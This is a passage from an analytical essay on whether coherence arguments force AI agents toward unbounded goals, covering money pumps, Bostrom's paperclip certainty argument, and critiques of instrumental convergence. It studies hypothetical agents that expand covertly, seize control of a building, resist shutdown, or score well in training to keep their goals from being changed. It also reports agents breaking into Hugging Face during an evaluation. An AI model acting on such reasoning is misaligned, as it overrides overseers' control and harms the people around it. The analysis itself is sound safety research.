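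Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proved an impossibility result that does not assume completeness, transitivity or even a utility function. Suppose there is an endless list of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. The agent prefers X₁ to X₀, and each later outcome is more than twice as good as the one before, in the sense that the agent would give up X₁ for an even chance of X₀ or X₂, give up X₂ for an even chance of X₀ or X₃, and so on. Now consider this lottery:

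X = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …

1. Replace X₀ in the lottery with an even gamble between X₀ and X₁, replace X₁ with an even gamble between X₀ and X₂, and continue in the same way.
2. The agent considers every replacement an improvement, so it should prefer the new lottery to X.
3. The new lottery gives X₀ with probability ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, X₁ with probability ¼, X₂ with probability ⅛, and so on. It is the same lottery as X.

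The agent would have to prefer X to itself. Avoiding this contradiction means giving up either the endless list of ever-better outcomes or the second step's principle that improving every part of an infinite lottery improves the whole. The proof does not use completeness, so an agent can't escape it by having preferential gaps elsewhere.

Russell and Isaacs point out that their principle does not quite require bounded utility. An agent could consider a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so that it preferred any chance of the aquarium to the certainty of the park. Its preferences would violate continuity without producing anything like a St Petersburg ticket. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) proves a general result for preferences that satisfy the infinite version of independence but not necessarily continuity. We can model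 an agent with such preferences as ranking its concerns by importance and having a bounded utility for each.

Nobody has found a true money pump for continuity, so this is the most the St Petersburg pump could establish. The pump would still rule out an agent that put a local goal first and broke ties by tonnes of matter, if the agent valued matter in proportion to the amount. A trader could run the pump with prizes of matter without affecting the local goal.

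### McGee's endless series of bets

The philosopher Vann McGee found a way to exploit an agent with unbounded utility without using St Petersburg tickets. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes his scheme. A bookmaker offers an endless series of bets on when a fair coin will first land tails. The table shows the first four bets, for someone who values money in proportion to the amount.

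| Bet | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$3 | – | – | – | $1.50 |
| 2 | −$4 | +$9 | – | – | $0.25 |
| 3 | – | −$10 | +$21 | – | $0.125 |
| 4 | – | – | −$22 | +$45 | $0.0625 |

Every bet is favourable on average, but someone who takes all of them always loses $1. If tails first comes up on toss 2, for example, they win $9 and lose $10. If it first comes up on toss 4, they win $45 but lose $46 on the fifth bet. (The first bet also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero.) From the second bet onwards, the gambler is twice as likely to lose as to win, so the stakes must more than double each time for each bet to stay favourable. The scheme therefore fails if the gambler's utility is bounded.

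Arntzenius and colleagues deny that these bets show unbounded utility to be irrational. Taking only the first k bets gains 2 − 2⁻ᵏ dollars on average, so someone who stops after ten can expect almost $2. A gambler who must choose all their bets at once should choose a good set, even though there is no best one. They need not take every bet that looks favourable in isolation. If the bets come one at a time, a gambler who can't commit to stopping may accept them all. Arntzenius and colleagues say that this gambler can't bind their future self, and they don't count that inability as irrational.

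### Why some philosophers keep unbounded utility

Bounded utility has strange consequences too. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Methuselah, who would give up $1 for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function fits them. Goodsell considers a function on which the value of happy lives approaches a limit. If enough people will be saved anyway, an agent with this function would prefer some chance of giving one person a chocolate bar to an equal chance of saving another 99 times as many people.

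In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call an approach "timid" if it can refuse an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They argue that timidity can make a choice depend on events in remote regions of space and time that the choice does not affect. For example, an agent with the capped paperclip function would have no reason to make any paperclips if it learned that ten already existed in another galaxy.

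Russell and Isaacs find cases like Methuselah's persuasive but admit that they are not sure what to think. The strangeness of bounded utility matters less for predicting what an AI system will do, because a system could have strange preferences. It matters more whether an agent with unbounded utility would ever encounter the money pump, and whether it would have to lose if it did.

**Perhaps nobody can offer such a lottery.** Richard Jeffrey replied to the St Petersburg paradox that anyone who offers the game is a liar, since no bank is large enough to cover every prize. Goodsell answers that the player does not need to be certain of being paid. The expected payment is still infinite if the player's trust falls slowly enough as the prizes grow. If the player thinks the bank has a 1/n chance of honouring a prize of 2ⁿ, the expected payment is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. If the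 chance is 1/n², the expected payment is 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64.

An agent with a linear utility function would also be safe if it were completely certain that the number of possible paperclips had a ceiling, because its utility would then have a maximum it could reach. Even a small chance that physics allows unlimited paperclips might bring the problem back.

**Very good outcomes may be very improbable.** An agent can keep its linear utility function if it believes enormous numbers of paperclips are improbable enough. Suppose it thinks that, whatever it does, the chance of more than 2ⁿ paperclips is below 3⁻ⁿ for every n. The expected number of paperclips is then finite for every plan, so no plan has the infinite expected value of a St Petersburg ticket, which the pump requires.

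A capable agent might not have beliefs like these. Many accounts of good reasoning give simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, and a simple hypothesis can involve a gigantic number. "There will be 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips" is a short sentence, so its probability may be far higher than one divided by that number. A plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a St Petersburg ticket also has infinite expected utility. If every plan had some such chance, the agent could not use expected utility to choose between them and would need another rule.

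**The agent may be resolute.** It could plan to refuse both of the trader's offers and then do so. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, since decision theory would guide the agent only when it made its plan. That objection is weak when the aim is to predict behavior, as it was with finite pumps. But the plan is harder to keep here. In the upfront pump for cyclic preferences, the agent had to turn down a cup of coffee it slightly preferred. Here, if A yields only 2 paperclips, the agent must keep them and turn down a ticket it values above any number of paperclips. Binding itself in advance would be easier, if it could do so for less than the trader's fee.

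**A theory of unbounded utility may be possible.** *Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) keeps completeness, transitivity and independence, but drops continuity for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. It also requires that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones always improves a lottery. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) defends the same general approach. The 2025 paper adds symmetry principles. The ranking of two lotteries stays the same if every utility in both is doubled, or if the same amount is added to each, and it reverses if every utility changes sign.

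These principles give exact values to some lotteries that have no expected utility. Consider a St Petersburg game with prizes of −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. Adding up its expected utility gives −1 + 1 − 1 + …, which never settles. But half the time the game ends at once with −2, and otherwise the player faces the same game with every prize multiplied by −2. If its value is v, then

v = ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−2v) = −1 − v

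so v = −½. Goodsell proves that the principles are consistent with one another. An ordinary St Petersburg ticket is still better than each of its prizes on this theory, however, so an agent that followed it would remain open to Russell and Isaacs's pump.

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) gives the ticket an infinite value that still obeys something like ordinary arithmetic. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. The contributions of all prizes up to N add up to log₂ N, rounded down. Ord replaces N with an infinite hyperreal number, ω, so the ticket is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. A half chance of the ticket is worth half as much, whereas half of ordinary infinity is still infinity. But the answer depends on the order of the sum. Adding up the contributions flip by flip gives ω, which is much larger.

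Ord objects to bounding utility because it changes how we rank finite options just to avoid a problem with infinite ones. He concedes that his theory violates a version of the sure-thing principle. Someone who traded a guaranteed outcome worth log₂ ω for the ticket would be certain to regret it, because every prize is finite and so worth less than what they gave up. His best guess is that we should abandon this version of the principle for infinite cases. An agent could therefore have consistent preferences under either his theory or Goodsell's, but neither theory protects it from a trader who really could offer the second ticket.

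### How much pressure toward boundedness is left

A trader is unlikely to run the St Petersburg pump in practice, because doing so would require offering a lottery with no largest prize and getting the agent to take it seriously. Training and competition are therefore unlikely to penalize an agent for being vulnerable to it. An agent that revised its preferences on theoretical grounds might still find the pump persuasive, but it would have to choose between unbounded utility and a principle about infinite lotteries that some philosophers reject.

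Extravagant promises are a more realistic problem. Suppose a stranger asks the linear agent for 100 paperclips and promises 10³⁰ in return. The agent hands them over if it puts the chance that he is telling the truth above 10⁻²⁸. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. It isn't a money pump, because the stranger might keep his promise, but a developer who saw a system give its resources to one liar after another would want to change the system.

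Capping utility would help. If the agent had few paperclips and its utility stopped rising at one million, it would pay only if it thought the chance that the promise would be kept was higher than about 1 in 10,000. The developer could instead train the agent to be more suspicious of larger promises, without changing its utility function. Developers have reason to teach suspicion anyway, since a gullible system is also vulnerable to ordinary fraud. That leaves only a little practical pressure toward bounded utility.

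Even if this pressure succeeded, it might not change the agent's behaviour. A cap of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paperclips is enough to defeat the St Petersburg pump, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent with that cap would make the same choices as the linear agent in any gamble over numbers of paperclips that could be made from those atoms. A cap of ten would change its behaviour greatly, but the pump gives it no reason to prefer the lower cap.

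## Whether a bounded or local goal still calls for expansion

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an agent whose utility stops rising at ten paperclips might still use the rest of the planet's resources, even though it would gain nothing from an eleventh paperclip. If he is right, agents with small goals would behave much like agents with enormous ones, so it would matter little that money-pump arguments don't determine how large a goal is.

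### Making sure of ten paperclips

*Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarizes the argument that a bounded goal can still call for expansion. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips, and it has apparently made them. It can still do better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. Its camera might be faulty, its memory of the count might be false, or one of the clips might be too bent to qualify. Checking for these errors takes instruments, computers and energy, and the agent always has a use for more of them. Bostrom called the result "infrastructure profusion".

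Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if there are ten paperclips and 0 if there are not. After an ordinary count, the chance that there are ten is 0.999999. With better instruments, the agent could find and replace a faulty clip, which would raise the chance to 0.9999999 and its expected utility by 0.0000009. If building the instruments has no downside and the agent cares about nothing else, it should build them, however small the gain. Each further round of checking might remove nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, so the gains would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

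The agent can't raise its chance of success above 1, so all the later rounds together are worth at most 0.000001, or one millionth of the value of the paperclips. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if everything that counts against expansion weighs less than this in total.

A goal that concerns only one place gives an agent similar reasons to expand. Bostrom points out that an agent caring only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to defend the planet, or to run computers that work out better ways to use it. He expects these resources to take very little effort to acquire once a machine can travel through space and copy itself, so even a tiny gain might justify collecting them.

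### What would stop the agent

**A cost of effort.** Suppose each round of checking costs the agent one billionth of the value of the paperclips.

| Round | Chance of ten paperclips afterwards | Gain, in billionths | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999999 | 900 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.99999999 | 90 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.999999999 | 9 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.9999999999 | 0.9 | No |

The agent stops after three rounds. If each round cost a millionth, it would never begin.

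A cost can limit expansion only if the agent minds it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say what expansion would cost an AI system without assuming something about its desires. An agent that cared only about paperclips would be indifferent to its electricity bill. Developers could try to make it care by penalizing computation during training, but the penalty would also have to cover delegated work, or the agent could build a second machine to do all the checking. Costs could also fall faster than gains. If each round of checking cost a twentieth as much as the one before, while the gain fell only to a tenth, the agent would never stop.

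Suppose an agent cares only about whether there are ten paperclips on a desk at noon today. After noon, it can't change the outcome, so more checking gains it nothing. Before noon, it can use only what it can get in time. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so nothing fetched from there could help with a deadline less than eight years off. But a capable agent with an hour left could still take over many computers.

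Even with a deadline, the agent has a reason to carry on after noon if effort still carries no penalty and it thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that its clock is fast. A very small penalty for effort would remove that reason.

Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind first would be irrational, because that would delay the delivery. After delivering the milk, though, the agent might keep checking that it had really done so, in case it needed to make another trip. Telling it to deliver the milk within ten minutes would largely prevent this.

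Suppose the agent also cares about the meadow next to its workshop, but only a thousandth as much as it cares about the paperclips. If it built a laboratory there, it would lose 0.001 in utility and gain at most 0.000001, so it leaves the meadow alone.

This protects only what the agent values, so it might build the laboratory on someone else's meadow. It may also use resources to become surer that its own meadow is safe. And if it wants ever more of the second thing it values, like the tonnes of matter in the earlier example of a mixed goal, that value is enough to make it expand.

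People may try to stop an agent that takes their resources, and if they succeed, the agent may lose the paperclips it already has. Expanding would risk almost all of its utility for a gain of 0.0000009, so it should hold back if the chance of losing its paperclips is more than about 1 in 1.1 million. An agent that could expand safely or in secret would not have this reason to hold back.

The calculation changes if the paperclips are in danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will clear the desk. The agent could reduce this to 1% by seizing control of the building, but there is a 2% chance that the attempt fails and the agent loses everything. Seizing the building raises its chance of keeping the paperclips from 90% to 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, so it is better than doing nothing. But if locking the clips in a drawer would also reduce the danger to 1%, the agent would do better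 to use the drawer, which gives it a 99% chance. A small goal gives an agent a strong reason to expand only if the goal is in serious danger and no modest precaution would work as well.

One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* suggested letting the agent settle for being 89% to 95% certain. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success doesn't need to keep checking. But a plan to turn the planet into counting machines also meets that threshold, so the agent would need another reason, such as a penalty for effort, to choose a smaller plan.

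### Benefits in the distant future

An agent may also care less about a benefit the later it comes. Suppose it discounts the future by 1% a year, so that a benefit t years away is worth 0.99ᵗ as much as the same benefit now. For a benefit 100,000 years away, roughly the time light takes to cross our galaxy, this fraction is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁵, or a decimal point followed by 436 zeros and then a 3.

The shape of the discounting matters as much as the rate. The table compares steady discounting with the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + 0.01t), which also starts at about 1% a year. Mazeika and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to GPT-4o's choices over delays of up to five years.

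| Delay in years | Value kept with steady discounting | Value kept on the hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% |
| 100,000 | About e⁻¹⁰⁰⁵ | 0.1% |

An agent that followed the hyperbolic curve might give up a star today for a galaxy in 100,000 years. An agent with steady discounting would refuse, because even a payoff a trillion times larger than the sacrifice would have to arrive within about 2,750 years to justify the trade.

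Steady discounting also limits how long an agent has reason to guard a small goal. If the agent wants ten paperclips to exist in every future year, more than 99.99% of the total value comes in the first thousand years, so it has almost no reason to prepare now for the death of the Sun.

But discounting does not stop expansion that pays off quickly. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an agent that always wants more resources will make any investment that doubles them within 69 years. It will then face the same choice again. Bostrom notes that the costs of later steps are also far in the future, so the agent discounts them as heavily as the benefits. It could therefore cross the galaxy through a long series of short-term investments without caring about anything 100,000 years away.

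### Two chess players

Grace argues that a utility maximizer has reason to transform the universe only if it puts enough weight on very distant outcomes compared with near ones. In her example, a player whose main concern is to win the chess game now under way, against the clock, has no reason to stop and gather resources for playing better chess later. With five minutes left on the clock, even a minute spent buying a faster computer would probably do more harm than good.

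The opposite case is an agent with Bales's "broadly-scoped" utility function, which counts every chess game won anywhere, at any time. This agent can always use another chess computer, as well as factories to make more of them and power stations to run them. Bales suggests that such agents would probably try to acquire resources and to survive.

Omohundro expected his chess machine to seek a spaceship. Bales's agent and Grace's player both aim to win at chess, and both could be perfectly coherent, but this prediction is reasonable only for Bales's agent.

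A goal that concerns one small event can still call for a lot of resources if it is difficult and has no deadline. Suppose an agent wants to win a single chess game that has no time limit. There are far too many possible positions to examine them all, so more computing power could keep improving its play for a very long time, and could raise its chance of winning by much more than a millionth.

### Instrumental convergence

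Part of the instrumental convergence thesis is that most goals give an agent a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom's list of widely useful means also includes survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking and better technology. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs.

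Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a recent defence in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI systems' goals to drivers' destinations, which vary widely even though nearly all drivers need to stop for fuel. They argue that a superintelligent system would prefer not to share the universe, so that it could devote more resources to "open-ended preferences that aren't fundamentally satiable". It would also prefer plans that were more likely to succeed, so it would avoid being shut down and prevent people from building a rival.

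A system with a small goal would also prefer reliable plans, but the paperclip calculations show that this preference may be very weak. Only a system with some open-ended preference would prefer an undivided universe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to care about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things. At least one of so many preferences seems quite likely to be open-ended, but that depends on how training produces preferences, not on whether they are coherent.

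Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. To predict whether an agent will seek resources, we also need to know what it would have to give up, the risks and its other options.

He then considers an agent whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each one, so he asks which actions the agent is more likely to choose. He counts even a slight tendency as convergence, such as a 26% chance of choosing one of four options. He finds tendencies to leave less to chance, to preserve one's desires, and to keep more choices available for later. The first gives Bostrom's certainty argument some support.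 But Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources, to survive, or to improve one's mind or technology.

Bales and colleagues criticize Gallow by pointing out that real AI systems do not get their desires at random, but they think this also weakens the case for instrumental convergence. That case depends on whether resources are useful for the goals that future systems actually have, and developers' intentions and training methods will limit those goals.

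Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. The tenth check of the paperclips would then promote the agent's goal, though far less than the first. We still need to know how much each check helps before we can say whether the agent will make it.

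The question of degree is also central to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, who argues that no leading defence of the thesis is strong enough to support predictions of catastrophe. He separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

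Thorstad has uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To establish the third claim, one must show that AI systems would lack such restraints or would value power enough to override them.

A common argument for the third claim is that AI systems will probably be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees, and that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but hardly a threat to humanity. He also asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer that aimed only to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but is weaker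 evidence about what a system would do, because an AI system might know exactly what its designers meant and still pursue something else, as *Superintelligence 12* notes.

Thorstad also examines theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define power, roughly, as how well an agent could expect to do if we didn't know which outcomes it valued. They prove that, for most ways of reassigning values to outcomes, an agent has more power when it has more options.

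Suppose a robot can shut down or settle permanently in one of two rooms. We assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes in every possible order. Shutting down has the highest value in two of the six orders, and one of the rooms does in the other four. In most of the orders, the robot therefore does better by staying on.

Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the robot can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, there are twelve possible outcomes, and the best one is in Dreamland in ten-twelfths of the ways of ranking them. By the same reasoning, we could make most AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see all the sheep-counting as much the same thing, then we cannot tell what an agent will want by counting outcomes,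 and the original result about shutdown loses its force too.

Thorstad adds that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which is much less than taking control of humanity. They also don't show that a trained system could easily have had the reassigned values. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would rob her if the values he gives these two outcomes were swapped, but it doesn't follow that only luck keeps him from being a robber.

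These objections show that the case for catastrophe needs evidence about what AI systems value, but they don't show that a system with a limited task will stay within its limits. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face when their only task was to complete an evaluation.

### The charge of circularity

Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals. Some writers go further and say that the vast majority of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to catastrophe. Two participants in the discussion of Ngo's *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* argue about this stronger claim.

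The defender argues that people have tried hard to think of safe goals for a superintelligence, and that every one has turned out to be dangerous when spelled out in detail, even "place this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else." The defender concludes that safe goals must be a tiny part of the space of possible goals.

The critic replies that this shows only that nobody can write the strawberry goal as a simple utility function over states of the world and safely give it to a maximizer. People can want to put a strawberry on a plate without wanting to take over the world, so a general intelligence can have such a goal. Nobody knows how to program a simple utility function into an advanced AI system either, so the difficulty of programming a goal is no reason to expect unlimited goals instead of limited ones.

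The critic therefore calls the argument circular, because it assumes that "goals are by default unbounded and consequentialist" to conclude that limited goals are hard to get. The critic adds that coherence theorems could independently support that premise if they showed that intelligent agents must have unbounded, consequentialist utility functions. But the theorems allow a utility function that gives 1 for a strawberry on a plate at noon and 0 for anything else.

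The defender asks the critic to imagine waking up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet. The aliens, who are much less intelligent than the critic, order the robot to put a berry on a plate. The critic could easily kill them, take over their computer and rescue friends back on Earth, so the defender concludes that the critic would surely not just move the berry.

This example shows that an agent may follow small instructions while having much larger goals, so we can't infer the size of its goals from the size of its tasks. But the person in the robot already cares about friends on Earth, so the example doesn't show that an agent that cared only about the berry would develop large goals.

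The defender denies having assumed that goals are unlimited, but concedes that the critic may be right. The charge of assuming unlimited goals seems fair against the claim about the vast majority of goals, if the only evidence for that claim is that people failed to write safe goals for a maximizer. The charge does not apply to Bostrom's certainty argument, which starts with a small goal but assumes that the agent cares about nothing else and can act with almost no downside.

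### Where a wide goal could come from

An AI system could still get a wide goal from its training or its developers. Most simply, someone could give it one, as a company might by telling a system to maximize revenue, which has no natural upper limit or end date. Bales and colleagues mention that people might even give AI systems the goal of seeking power, in which case instrumental convergence wouldn't be needed to explain their power-seeking. Grace doubts that there is much economic demand for very long-term goals, because people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years.

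A system might also learn a wider goal than its developers intended. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect shields as protection from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. In both cases, something that had been useful in training became a goal in itself. Thorstad points out that many such examples come from very simple systems, and expects these mistakes to become rarer as systems train in more varied environments. The experiments show how a goal can change, but the agents stayed inside small virtual worlds, so the results don't show that a goal will grow to cover the universe.

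Training on long tasks is a more direct way to make a goal extend further into the future. Suppose every task lasts a week, and one agent cares only about its score for that week while another cares about its total score over all time. If nothing they do this week affects later scores, they behave identically, and training can't distinguish them. Now suppose they can take 8 points this week instead of 10 to earn more next month. The long-term agent takes the 8 points, and training pushes it towards caring only about the present week. If each task lasts two months, the same sacrifice may raise the task's total score, in which case training rewards it.

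Longer tasks therefore reward planning further ahead, but only up to the end of the task. An agent with a long-term goal might also work out that training would change that goal if it scored badly, and so take all 10 points for now. Bales and colleagues discuss the general danger that systems will appear safe during development and become dangerous after release.

Grace thought it unclear whether training on short-term goals would produce agents with very long-term ones, but said it might. Even a month-long training task is very short compared with the time it would take to settle the galaxy. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical systems on tasks lasting a day, a week and a month, then giving each the option to sacrifice something now for a larger gain that would come only after a delay longer than any of its training tasks.
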